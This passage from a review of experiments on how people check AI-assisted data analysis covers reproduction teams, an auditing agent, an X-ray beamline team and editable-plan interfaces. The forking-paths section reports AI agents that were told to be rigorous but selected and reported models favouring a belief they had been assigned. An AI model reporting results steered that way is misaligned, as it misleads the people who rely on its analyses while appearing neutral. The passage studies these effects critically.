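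The quiz doesn't show that anyone lost skills. Participants spent at most 90 minutes on a task and didn't know a test would follow. The quiz had five questions, which can detect only a narrow range of learning. The researchers never asked anyone to repeat a task without ChatGPT, which would have been the clearest test of how much of the 49-point gain people could keep.

### Wider capability or unchecked acceptance

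Candelon and colleagues read the trial as evidence that ChatGPT lets people do work they couldn't do before, at 75 to 90 percent of a specialist's level. The main scores support this, as do the results by coding experience. On the statistical task, ChatGPT raised the scores of people who had never coded by 31 points and those of competent coders by 16, which narrowed the coders' lead from 24 points to 8.

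A more cautious reading is that people accept what they can't evaluate, and that their work looks better because the tool's output is usually good. The low rate of fully correct code fits this reading, as do the unaided group's trouble finding errors and the misplaced confidence in GPT-4. There is also weak evidence for it in the scores of participants who had been overconfident in GPT-4 beforehand. ChatGPT raised their statistics scores by 16 points and everyone else's by 25. The gap was in the same direction on the other two tasks, but none of the three differences was statistically significant. Wiles and colleagues report no evidence that overconfidence did harm, which is fair for the average score on tasks with nothing at stake.

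The two readings are compatible, because following an assistant that is usually right raises people's average score even if they can't recognise its mistakes. The trial measured the gain in scores well, but hardly measured whether people recognised bad advice. Sack and colleagues note that most consultants had cleaned data with other software, so they knew roughly what correct output should look like. On a task where they lacked that background, the same gain in average score could come with more unnoticed errors. Candelon and colleagues themselves advise companies to have specialists review such work.

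The choice of tasks favoured the positive result. Wiles and colleagues picked problems that GPT-4 could handle and explain well but not finish alone, where its help should be most useful. In an earlier BCG experiment on work within the consultants' own field, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly did worse than those who worked without it.

BCG also has a commercial interest, since it sells companies advice on AI. Its report answers the question of whether AI can extend workers' abilities with "an unequivocal yes". Most of the researchers worked or had worked for BCG, one was an OpenAI employee, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment. They did publish the failure to learn and the growing overconfidence, neither of which helps BCG sell its AI advice. The paper is more restrained than the report and states that non-technical workers with AI are not interchangeable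 with data scientists.

The trial used the spring 2024 version of GPT-4, and later models are far more capable. They would probably raise the scores on all three tasks and get more of the coding answers entirely right. Non-specialists would then have fewer errors to catch but less practice catching them. The plan with its steps in the wrong order would still look as reasonable to someone who didn't know why the order matters.

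## Researchers reviewing finished analyses with and without AI help

Unlike participants in the statistical task at BCG, people who review finished research rarely get hints about possible errors. In the largest experiment on this kind of review, teams of researchers who checked published social-science papers without AI found an average of 1.7 major errors, while teams that could use ChatGPT found 0.7. In a much smaller experiment, by contrast, reviewers with an AI agent built for auditing found far more planted errors than reviewers who had only a paper and its code.

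### Reproducing papers in teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, report on seven one-day events held in 2024. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers formed 103 teams, usually of three people, and randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions:

- **Human-only** (33 teams, 92 people). No AI tools were allowed.
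- **AI-assisted** (35 teams, 93 people). Teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- **AI-led** (35 teams, 103 people). Teams had to work through ChatGPT. They could ask it to summarise the article, but could not read the article or look at the data and code themselves.

Each team received a paper from a leading journal, along with its data and code, and had seven hours for three tasks. The first was to run the code and obtain a few results that the organisers had selected. The second was to look for errors, such as badly merged datasets or control variables that differed between the code and the article. The third was to propose and run up to two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds up under different choices.

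Every event included two papers with coding errors that the organisers had already found but not disclosed. They classed an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested, for instance by distorting the outcome variable. A robustness check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the paper's method supported its claims.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
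|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 33 of 33 (100%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 29 of 35 (83%) |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 29 of 33 (88%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |
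| Reported running two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Access to ChatGPT made no measurable difference to reproduction or robustness checks. The human-only and AI-assisted teams differed significantly only in the number of major errors they found. One possible reason is that teams can tell when a reproduction fails, because the code stops or the number doesn't match the one in the article, but nothing alerts them when they overlook a coding error.

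### How firm the major-error result is

After adjusting for the event, the software and the seniority of team members, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (95 percent interval 0.30 to 1.74). Without the adjustment, the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers compared the groups on seven main outcomes, which increases the chance that at least one difference is due to chance alone. After a simple correction that multiplies each p-value by seven, the adjusted result is still significant (0.006 becomes about 0.04), but the unadjusted one is not.

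The number of major errors found also varied widely among the human-only teams (mean 1.7, standard deviation 2.6). Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all other groups, so much of the advantage of working without AI may come from these teams.

A second measure shows less harm from AI assistance. The average team missed 85 percent of the errors the organisers already knew about. The shares missed, calculated from the adjusted differences, were roughly 78 percent for human-only teams, 82 percent for AI-assisted teams and 93 percent for AI-led teams. The four-point gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance, since its 95 percent interval runs from −5 to 14 points.

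Those shares are high even for experienced researchers with most of a day to work. The professionals in the 2024 verification study noticed an issue in most of the flawed analyses, but each analysis covered a single question. A published paper comes with long scripts and several datasets, and its errors may be anywhere in them.

### Did ChatGPT make reviewers less careful?

The results are compatible with overreliance on ChatGPT. A team might ask it to look for errors, receive a list of minor ones and stop searching. AI-assisted teams found more minor errors and fewer major ones than human-only teams, although the difference in minor errors was not significant. They found as many errors in data preparation, but about 0.6 fewer in the regression analysis (p = 0.07). Finding regression errors often means comparing the article with the code line by line, which people may be tempted to leave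 to ChatGPT.

Among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors, the opposite of what overreliance would suggest. But the difference was not significant, and the comparison involves only 35 teams, which chose for themselves how much to use ChatGPT.

Effort may also have differed between the groups. All participants became co-authors of the paper regardless of how well they did, and there were no performance prizes. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers proud of their coding skills may have tried harder without AI, while people with ChatGPT may have shifted some of the responsibility to it. Less effort by the people with ChatGPT could produce the same gap in major errors, even if none of them believed a wrong answer from it.

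The organisers published the teams' ChatGPT conversations, so researchers could count how often ChatGPT labelled flawed code as sound and how often the team then moved on. These counts would give an overreliance rate, which cannot be calculated from the number of errors found.

In April 2025, the researchers also held focus groups with 25 participants. Those from AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no such advantage. They described giving it small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, while making the conceptual decisions themselves. If most teams worked this way, ChatGPT mainly helped them with execution. The participants already knew the experiment's main results, which may have influenced how they explained them.

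### What the AI-led teams can and cannot show

The AI-led condition is not a good test of how well people supervise an AI. Its rules prohibited participants from reading the material they needed to check ChatGPT's work, and the organisers relied on participants' honesty to enforce this. The rules also put ChatGPT at a disadvantage by requiring it to try the analysis in Python first, although the papers' code was written in Stata or R. Participants could run code on their own computers only if the Python attempt failed.

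The teams had access to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main models during the 2024 events. Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37 percent reproduction rate as a lower bound, and the title of a later paper, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), suggests that this figure is already out of date. It is harder to predict how newer models would change the comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams. A better assistant would probably point out more of the major errors, but its users might search less on their own.

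### An agent built for auditing

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and the teams had to work out for themselves how to use it for review. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested a more specialised tool. DiscoveryAgent is a system of AI agents that carries out long research projects and saves its code, results and reasoning at every step. A separate "audit agent" can search this record, find the code behind a claim and rerun an analysis.

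The researchers generated a paper about a project in which DiscoveryAgent had built a model to predict how mutations affect proteins. They planted errors in the paper that misrepresented what the code or logs showed. Eight reviewers then had up to an hour to find problems. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved research record and the audit agent.

| Result | Paper and code only | With the record and audit agent |
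|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |

Queen and colleagues report that reviewers with the agent found 14 times as many errors. The ratio is fragile because the reviewers without the agent found only one planted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7. With four people in each group, a permutation test would give a p-value of only about 0.03 even if every reviewer with the agent did better than every reviewer without it. The audit agent's advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

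It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the agent. The reviewers who had it could also consult the research record, and some planted errors may have been hard or impossible to find without it. A test in which AI did all the reviewing suggests that access to the record matters. The researchers falsified 25 of 50 claims from a different DiscoveryAgent project and asked an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol to identify them. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that were flagged, was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

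The reviewers with the audit agent reported 19 problems that did not match a planted error, and the other reviewers reported 20. Some of these may have been false alarms and others real weaknesses in DiscoveryAgent's work. The published comparison does not separate the two, so it cannot show how often reviewers accepted a false alarm from the audit agent.

In at least one case, a reviewer disputed a statistical inconsistency that the agent had flagged. The reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim after distinguishing between the two quantities involved. An agent should do this when the reviewer is right, but one that concedes too easily could also drop a correct finding when a confident reviewer objects. The experiment did not test for this.

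The experiments by Brodeur and colleagues and by Queen and colleagues tested different tools on different kinds of errors, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The social-science teams used the general-purpose models available in 2024 to look for errors that real researchers had made. The planted errors in the DiscoveryAgent paper contradicted a detailed record, and the audit agent was designed to search that record. The agent would be less useful against a mistake like the one in the November returns question, where the explanation, code and result all agreed.

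### Who caught the errors at an X-ray beamline

Reviewers can also work alongside AI agents and correct them during a project. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) examined three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents used an X-ray beam to map films made of tiny crystals. A lead agent divided up the work, and four specialised agents operated the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and produced reports.

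Afterwards, an AI system read the complete transcripts and listed every correction, noting who had made the error and who had caught it first. The scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the specialised agents' errors in the three experiments, while other agents caught 54, 66 and 44 percent.

| Specialised agents' errors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total corrected | 24 | 64 | 57 |
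| Caught by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
| Caught by another agent | 13 (54%) | 42 (66%) | 25 (44%) |
| Caught by the agent that made the error | 8 (33%) | 14 (22%) | 17 (30%) |

These figures leave out the lead agent, which made more errors than the four specialised agents combined. With the lead agent included, the scientist caught 19, 9 and 21 percent of all the agents' errors, and agents other than the one that made the error caught 38, 62 and 34 percent.

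The transcripts contain only errors that someone caught, so the percentages are not detection rates. Counting any errors that nobody noticed would lower every share, including the scientist's 26 percent of the specialised agents' errors in the third experiment. A mistaken remark about a setting also counts the same as a fault that could spoil the measurements. Between 32 and 41 percent of all corrections needed only a clarification and no change to code or settings.

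The scientist often caught different kinds of errors than the agents did. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. But the scientist saw on a map that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent responsible then found and fixed the error in its code. Another time, the scientist noticed that the measurements were drifting towards the wrong crystal structure.

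Luthra and colleagues conclude that agents often diagnose problems from code and logs, while people check whether the output makes physical sense. The scientist often started from the data artifacts, to use the verification study's term. Even a small share of the catches can therefore be valuable if the other participants would have missed those errors. But all three experiments involved the same scientist, so the results may reflect one person's habits and expertise.

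### Opposite conclusions without an obvious flaw

All these reviewers were looking for errors. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied analyses that could mislead even without errors. The title refers to the many defensible choices an analyst makes, like those that differed among the 29 teams in the football study.

The researchers gave AI agents four questions on which scientists have disagreed: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each agent was assigned a view in a short paragraph. For immigration and coffee, half the agents were assigned the view that the effect was positive and half that it was negative. For the other two questions, half were assigned the view that there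 was an effect and half a sceptical view.

Apart from that paragraph, all agents working on a question had the same data and instructions. They were told to analyse the data rigorously, and nobody told them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents worked on each combination of belief and question, producing 160 analyses in total.

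The agents' reported results followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. Agents with favourable views of immigration tended to report that it increased support for welfare, while those with unfavourable views tended to report a decrease. The average gap was 0.020, about 72 percent of the 0.028 gap between researchers with opposing views in an earlier study of the same data by 42 human teams.

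Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents' conclusions still differed in the direction of their beliefs, although the gap shrank to 0.008. This remaining gap could not have arisen because one side found a true effect that the other missed.

The gap developed in two stages. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round but gradually tried different kinds of models. At the end, they tended to select a model that suited their belief better than the average model from their last round.

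The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The agent with an unfavourable view of immigration took them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with a favourable view objected that differences between countries could be distorting the result, and planned to add controls to compare each country with itself over time. A reviewer could accept either argument, but the agents were biased in which results they questioned.

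### What the reviewers agreed on

Another AI model, GPT-5.4, reviewed all 160 analyses for major methodological errors and passed 137 (86 percent). Miao and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between agents with opposing beliefs on any of the four questions. Their results on the agents' conclusions include only the analyses that passed.

The researchers also asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to review 40 of the analyses, ten for each question, with five for each belief. Three people judged each analysis, making 120 judgements. The reviewers didn't know that an AI had done the analysis or what belief it had been given. On average, they passed 69 percent of the analyses, and 31 of the 40 (78 percent) got a pass from at least two of their three reviewers.

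The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but is less likely to be misleadingly low when most items fall into one category. If each reviewer passed 69 percent of the analyses, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60 percent of the time. Two reviewers who each passed 69 percent at random would agree 57 percent of the time.

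The AI reviewer matched the majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses (70 percent, AC1 = 0.52). A reviewer who passed every analysis would have matched it on 31. The human check therefore supports the claim that most of the analyses looked acceptable to specialists, but gives little reason to think the AI reviewer could identify the bad ones.

Reviewers' low agreement on which analyses are flawed also weakens the finding that the two sides' analyses were equally good, because verdicts this inconsistent could obscure a real difference in quality. The groups were also small. With 20 analyses on each side of a question and a pass rate of 86 percent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in pass rates is more than 20 percentage points.

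Reviewers also worked from structured summaries of the variables, exclusions, controls and model, without seeing the code. Miao and colleagues chose this level of detail because it resembles what readers get in a typical publication. Reviewers could therefore judge the analysis plan but could not find the kind of coding errors that Brodeur's teams looked for. Some of the 137 analyses may contain mistakes that would have been visible in the code.

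### Why checking for flaws is not enough

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant how to test whether immigration affects support for welfare, and it recommends a regression across all countries with controls for age and income. She checks the plan and the code carefully, finds nothing wrong and reports a negative effect. If the assistant had recommended comparing each country with itself over time, she might have checked that plan just as carefully, approved it and reported a different result.

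Her checking would have worked as intended in both cases. She followed no wrong suggestion, so her overreliance rate would be zero, but the assistant would have determined her conclusion. Catching flaws protects an analyst from bad plans, but the assistant can still steer her to one of several sound plans because she would find no flaw in any of them. Only a measure of anchoring would detect that influence.

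Miao and colleagues showed that agents can produce acceptable-looking plans with opposite results, but they did not give those plans to human analysts, so their experiment does not measure how often people would adopt them. The beliefs in the experiment were also explicit and one-sided. An ordinary assistant may have no such leaning, or may pick one up from how an analyst phrases her request. It could then strengthen the view she already had, which she would be even less likely to notice.

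The low cost makes the problem harder to contain. Each agent's analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone could run 100 for under $200 and publish the most convenient one. A reader who saw only the final paper couldn't know about the other 99.

To make such choices visible, Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", short for multiverse value:

m = Pr(an analysis plan gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one)

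The researchers estimate the m-value by having AI agents produce many plausible analyses of the same data. If 6 out of 200 gave a result at least as extreme as the published one, the m-value would be 0.03. A p-value, by contrast, takes the analysis plan as given.

When the researchers applied this to the study with 42 human teams, 13.5 percent of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05. About 5 percent would have if the teams' results had followed the same distribution as the agents'. The excess could mean that some teams selected striking results, or that human researchers consider reasonable plans that the agents rarely try. An unusual plan may be the best one, for example if its author knows about a defect in the data that most analysts overlook.

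## Letting analysts edit the AI's assumptions and plan: the task decomposition experiment

An AI assistant can show analysts the choices it is about to make and let them make changes first. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested two such interfaces with 18 experienced analysts in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. The analysts felt more in control than with an ordinary chat and found the AI's work easier to check, but they were no faster and needed about as much help to reach correct answers.

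### Assumptions that analysts did not see

The idea came partly from an earlier study, *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science* (Chopra, Singha and colleagues, 2023), in which 14 professional data scientists used ChatGPT on records of emergency calls in New York. This version of ChatGPT could not open the data, so participants had to describe it in their prompts, and ChatGPT guessed what they left out. All 14 had to correct or adjust a prompt because ChatGPT had made an assumption they did not expect.

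In one task, participants split a column that contained a borough, an area code and a zip code, but some rows had no zip code. If ChatGPT's code crashed because it assumed that every row was complete, the error message pointed to the problem. But 11 participants received code that ran without an error, and they never discovered that zip codes were missing.

Participants did better when the mistake was visible in ChatGPT's answer. Six objected when ChatGPT suggested using the time of the incident and the time of arrival as predictors in a model of how long crews took to arrive. Response time is the difference between those two times, so the model would have been predicting a number from the values used to calculate it.

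Participants spent 64 percent of their working time writing prompts, 27 percent adapting the code, and only about 9 percent checking it. Chopra and colleagues proposed a panel where analysts could see and edit the assumptions that they and the assistant were making.

Before building such an interface, Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied 15 people who regularly analysed data. They used a version of ChatGPT with a plugin that could open datasets and run code. Of their 301 prompts, 106 directed how the AI should do the work, 76 explored the data, 57 helped to verify results and 21 asked for explanations. In 36 prompts (12 percent), participants corrected an assumption the AI had made. This count includes only the assumptions they noticed.

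Even with access to the data, participants lost track of assumptions that had built up during the conversation, and some asked the AI to undo a step or start again. Each conversation contained about 20 AI messages, which averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of interpretation each.

### Phasewise and Stepwise on one query

The two interfaces divide an analysis into parts that the analyst can edit, but in different ways. One query in the study was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a table of groceries. This is easy to get wrong because a search for the exact brand name misses Nivea's several sub-brands, and the rating column needs cleaning before a program can read it as numbers.

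Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases. The entries in this example are invented, but the steps are those of the system:

1. **Assumptions.** The system lists the columns it considers relevant, such as brand and rating, with assumptions about each. Every assumption comes with an action, for example "Brand names are uniform: keep rows where the brand is Nivea". The analyst can open a frequency table of the brands, find "Nivea Men" and rewrite the entry. She can also add or remove columns and edit the assumptions about the output.
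2. **Execution plan.** The system turns the edited assumptions into steps in plain language: filter the brands, convert the ratings, sort the products and show five. She can change these steps, add others, or tick optional ones that the system suggests.
3. **Code.** The system writes code for the whole task and runs it. She can edit and rerun the code and inspect the tables it produces.

Stepwise handles one subgoal at a time:

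1. After loading the data, the system proposes a subgoal, such as finding the Nivea products, with a few assumptions and actions.
2. The analyst edits these, and the system writes and runs code for that subgoal only. She can look at the resulting table and see whether "Nivea Men" is in it.
3. The system then proposes the next subgoal, such as cleaning the ratings, and continues until the task is finished.

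Both interfaces also had a side panel where analysts could ask about a piece of code, generate a replacement for a selected line, or run a separate query on the data without affecting the main analysis.

The comparison system was a chat similar to ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. It also listed its assumptions, but went straight on to write and run code for the whole task. Analysts couldn't edit the assumptions or the code, and had to request changes in follow-up prompts. All three systems used GPT-4 Turbo, but they differed in several features at once, so any difference in results could come from the editable assumptions, the editable code, the side panel or the division into parts.

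### Six tasks that the AI always got wrong

The 18 participants came from a large research university. All were proficient in Python, and 13 had at least three years of data analysis experience. Each person did two tasks on each of the three systems, and the researchers varied the order of the systems. This gave 108 task episodes, 36 per system.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues took queries written by professional data scientists and altered some of the data to make the tasks harder. They then ran each query ten times on each system to confirm that the AI always failed without help. The AI generated the mistakes itself, but the researchers had made sure they would occur.

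| Query | What the AI failed to handle |
|---|---|
| Five highest-rated Nivea products | Sub-brands; ratings that needed cleaning |
| Most common tag for each anime theme | Several themes in one cell; inconsistent capital letters |
| Twenty most popular Korean dramas with a single genre | Genres marked "Unknown"; extreme outliers in votes |
| Ten best-paid remote positions at US companies | Untidy country codes; the column that shows remote work |
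| Five films with the highest return on investment | Budgets that needed cleaning; missing revenue figures |
| Three lowest-scoring basketball matches | Choosing the score columns; adding up scores by game and round |

The researchers told participants they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. When a participant believed the result was correct, the experimenter checked it and gave a hint if a problem remained. Participants could receive up to two hints per task and had 15 minutes to finish.

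### What participants got right

| Outcome | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks not completed, out of 36 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time | 543 seconds | 658 seconds | 588 seconds |

Participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks (94 percent), some of them with hints. On 31 occasions, they declared a task finished while at least one problem remained. They therefore solved at least 70 tasks (65 percent) without a hint, and more if some tasks took two hints.

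The number of hints is the experiment's closest measure of overreliance, because each hint came after a participant accepted a wrong result. Stepwise users needed fewer hints than chat users, but the differences among the three systems were far from significant (p = 0.606). If every hint was for a separate task, participants needed one in 36 percent of task attempts with the chat and 22 percent with Stepwise. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on that 14-point difference would be about 21 points, so Stepwise could have prevented a substantial share of these mistakes or none of them.

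By contrast, four of the seven unfinished tasks were in Stepwise, although one participant accounted for three of the seven. Hints and unfinished tasks together total 14 for the chat and 12 for each of the other systems. Completion times did not differ significantly either, and the researchers treat them as rough because participants were thinking aloud.

People would probably accept more wrong results outside the laboratory than they did here. Participants knew that the experimenter would check their answers, and after a few tasks they could have worked out that the AI was always wrong at first. The experimenter had also explained the relevant columns. Another limitation is that no task came with a correct AI analysis, so the experiment can't show whether the new interfaces led people to change things that were already right.

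Kazemitabaar and colleagues counted 82 separate queries on the data, 26 questions about code and 17 requests to generate code in the side panel. Three quarters of the data queries were attempts to understand the data and its limitations. Several participants then used what they learned in the plan. One plotted a column's distribution before choosing a threshold for outliers, and another added a step to the execution plan so that the output would include more columns to check. The researchers do not report how many assumptions or plan steps participants edited.

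### What participants said

In a questionnaire after using each system, participants rated both new interfaces significantly higher than the chat for control over the analysis, ease of stepping in to fix mistakes and ease of verification. The verification result only just met the significance threshold, which the researchers had adjusted for multiple comparisons. Ratings did not differ significantly for ease of steering, ease of solving the tasks or sense of success.

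Feeling in control is valuable because people may give up on a tool that frustrates them. But it does not show that participants had more control over the result, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues leave measuring actual control to future work. Participants may also have favoured the new interfaces for their novelty, or because they guessed that the researchers had designed them.

Participants valued Phasewise for its overview. Seven of the 18 liked having the statistics and assumptions for each column together. One participant found the "Unknown" genre in the drama data this way and corrected the assumption at once. But participants felt significantly more overwhelmed by information in Phasewise than in the chat, and some disliked having to work through the assumptions and the plan before seeing any result.

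Stepwise showed less at a time. Participants said they could concentrate on each step, find mistakes more easily and think about unusual cases as they went along. Its main drawback was that they couldn't see later steps in advance. Four people criticised this, and one felt less confident because of it. An analyst using Stepwise may approve several sensible steps before she sees where they lead, whereas in Phasewise she can judge the plan as a whole.

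Five participants sometimes preferred to steer the AI through ordinary chat because they found it quicker or more predictable, and one said it took less effort. The researchers consider Stepwise the best balance of the three. The ratings support this view better than the number of completed tasks does.

### Does an editable plan reduce anchoring?

Editable assumptions could plausibly make analysts more critical of the AI's choices. Analysts can't reconsider a choice they don't know the AI has made. A list of assumptions makes those choices visible, and an edit box invites analysts to disagree. One participant said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas with the chat's fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". The chat also displayed its assumptions, so for this participant, being invited to edit them mattered as well as seeing them.

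Phasewise also showed the AI's assumptions next to statistics from the original data, which help the analyst check those assumptions without relying on the AI's own procedure. The participant who found the "Unknown" genre did so by looking at these statistics.

However, the analyst still starts from the AI's draft. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) does the same for everyday tasks, with users editing a plan written by a language model. A draft can anchor an analyst through what it includes, because keeping an entry takes less effort than replacing it, and through what it omits. She can disagree with a listed assumption about brand names, but she can't see an assumption that the AI failed to list. The experts who started from an AI's topics for the policy interviews likewise ended up with a shorter list.

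Participants also avoided editing early assumptions because the system then regenerated everything that followed, and any edits they had made to later steps disappeared from the current version. Early choices, such as which columns and rows to use, are often the most important in an analysis plan, but they became harder to change as the work went on. In some cases, the AI also appeared to write code without applying an edited assumption, so an analyst could correct the plan and still get the original analysis.

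Another problem is that participants often wanted to see a result before examining the plan. One preferred to "look at the result first and if the result was nonsense then go back". Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that future tools could attempt the whole task first and then invite detailed corrections. That would save effort, but an analyst who reopens the plan only when she dislikes the answer will accept plausible answers without checking how they were produced. The AI agents in the immigration experiment were similarly selective.

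Even frequent checking can have mixed effects. One participant "felt less need for validation" with Stepwise because they had inspected the output after every step. That is reasonable if the inspections were thorough, but a plan can be wrong even when each step works, as with the November returns question.

The experiment can't settle how the AI's plans influenced participants' own, because nobody recorded what participants would have planned without the AI. Its tasks also had correct answers, so moving away from the AI's draft was always an improvement. When several plans are defensible, the AI's draft may contain no mistake that would prompt an analyst to edit it. The researchers observe that users still face choices such as the type of regression, but experience them as secondary to steering the AI and checking its output.

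### Editing a draft or writing a plan first

A later study looked directly at how people edit AI-written plans. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists a plan with deliberate flaws and asked them to improve it without using AI. They then criticised a finished analysis, again without AI. More than half of them raised most of the flaws stated outright in the text. 70 percent, for example, objected to leaving out employees who had not adopted the AI tool under study. But almost nobody raised flaws that required comparing a claim with the evidence. All 20 missed the flaw in a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean when the actual correlations were close to zero.

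This suggests that editable assumptions will help most when the AI states a wrong assumption plainly. They will help less when an assumption sounds reasonable and only the data can show that it is false, like the assumption in the ChatGPT study that the zip codes were complete.

The same 20 people had first spent 30 minutes working with an AI agent on a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so the model needed a substitute. By default, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used as predictors, so the model's high accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it.

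Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem. Both were data scientists who had explored the data and divided up the task themselves instead of pasting the whole assignment into the agent. Their expertise may explain their success better than this approach does. Even so, one of them said, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it," and felt more involved in what the AI had produced than in their own original thinking.

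An invented example shows what an analyst might gain by planning before she sees the AI's draft. Suppose ten choices matter in an analysis. She would think of six on her own, and the draft lists seven. If the two lists overlap as much as chance predicts, she would think of 60 percent of the three choices the draft omits, or 1.8 on average. If she writes her own list first and then adds the AI's, she would cover an average of 8.8 choices. If she starts from the draft and looks no further because of it, she would cover seven. The draft would still improve on the six she would have found alone, but she would miss some choices she would have thought of without it.

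A drawback of planning first is that analysts may finish less of the analysis. In the employee study, the notebooks of the participants who best understood their analysis were 30 percent complete on average, compared with 76 percent for the others. The data scientist who described the pull of the draft understood the work fully but finished only an eighth of it. The gap might have been smaller if participants had had more than 30 minutes, but many analysts work to deadlines.

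A cheaper option is to keep the AI's draft and make the analyst think about it before she can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

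- **Assumptions.** Participants picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or in their own words.
- **What if.** They chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** They answered the question about assumptions and then the one about changes.
- **No question.** They clicked a button to proceed.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is another reason not to judge these designs by ratings alone. Combining the questions had no clear benefit.

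Writing tasks differ from data analysis, but the result suggests a change to Phasewise and Stepwise. Both systems wrote out the assumptions for the analyst, who could approve them without reading them. Ghosh and colleagues instead required people to work out at least one assumption before continuing. This requirement is also more specific than the general warning that had little effect in the topic-labelling experiment. For the Nivea query, the system could show the step "keep Nivea products" and ask the analyst what must be true of the brand names for that step to work. She would then have a reason to look at the brand column before seeing the AI's answer.

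## Displays for following and correcting a data-analysis agent while it works

When a display organises an agent's work into steps, people follow the work more easily and trust the results more. There is little evidence that they accept fewer wrong results. In an experiment with an agent that browses the web, 12 people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary log of its actions and 11 of 24 with a redesigned display. With the redesigned display, they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

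Stepwise and Phasewise, the interfaces that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested, let the analyst edit assumptions before the system wrote code. A more autonomous agent may clean, explore and model the data without stopping. It leaves a log, or trace, of its reasoning, code, commands and output. To change one of the agent's choices, an analyst must first find that choice in the log.

### Why analysts stop reading the log

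In *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who had used ChatGPT for at least five data-analysis sessions. ChatGPT hid its code by default, and seven of the eight hardly ever opened it while the model was working, turning to other things until it finished. Six inspected the code afterwards, especially when the result was important, but seven found it hard to check. One asked ChatGPT to "write code like a freshman" because its syntax was too advanced.

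In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) watched seven data scientists use an AI coding tool and a more autonomous agent, and the participants had similar trouble. One couldn't tell from the output whether the system was cleaning data or training a model. Three relied on the tool unless a result looked wrong, an approach that misses errors that look plausible, like the misleadingly accurate model in Ma and colleagues' study.

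### A diagram, a storyline and five levels of summary

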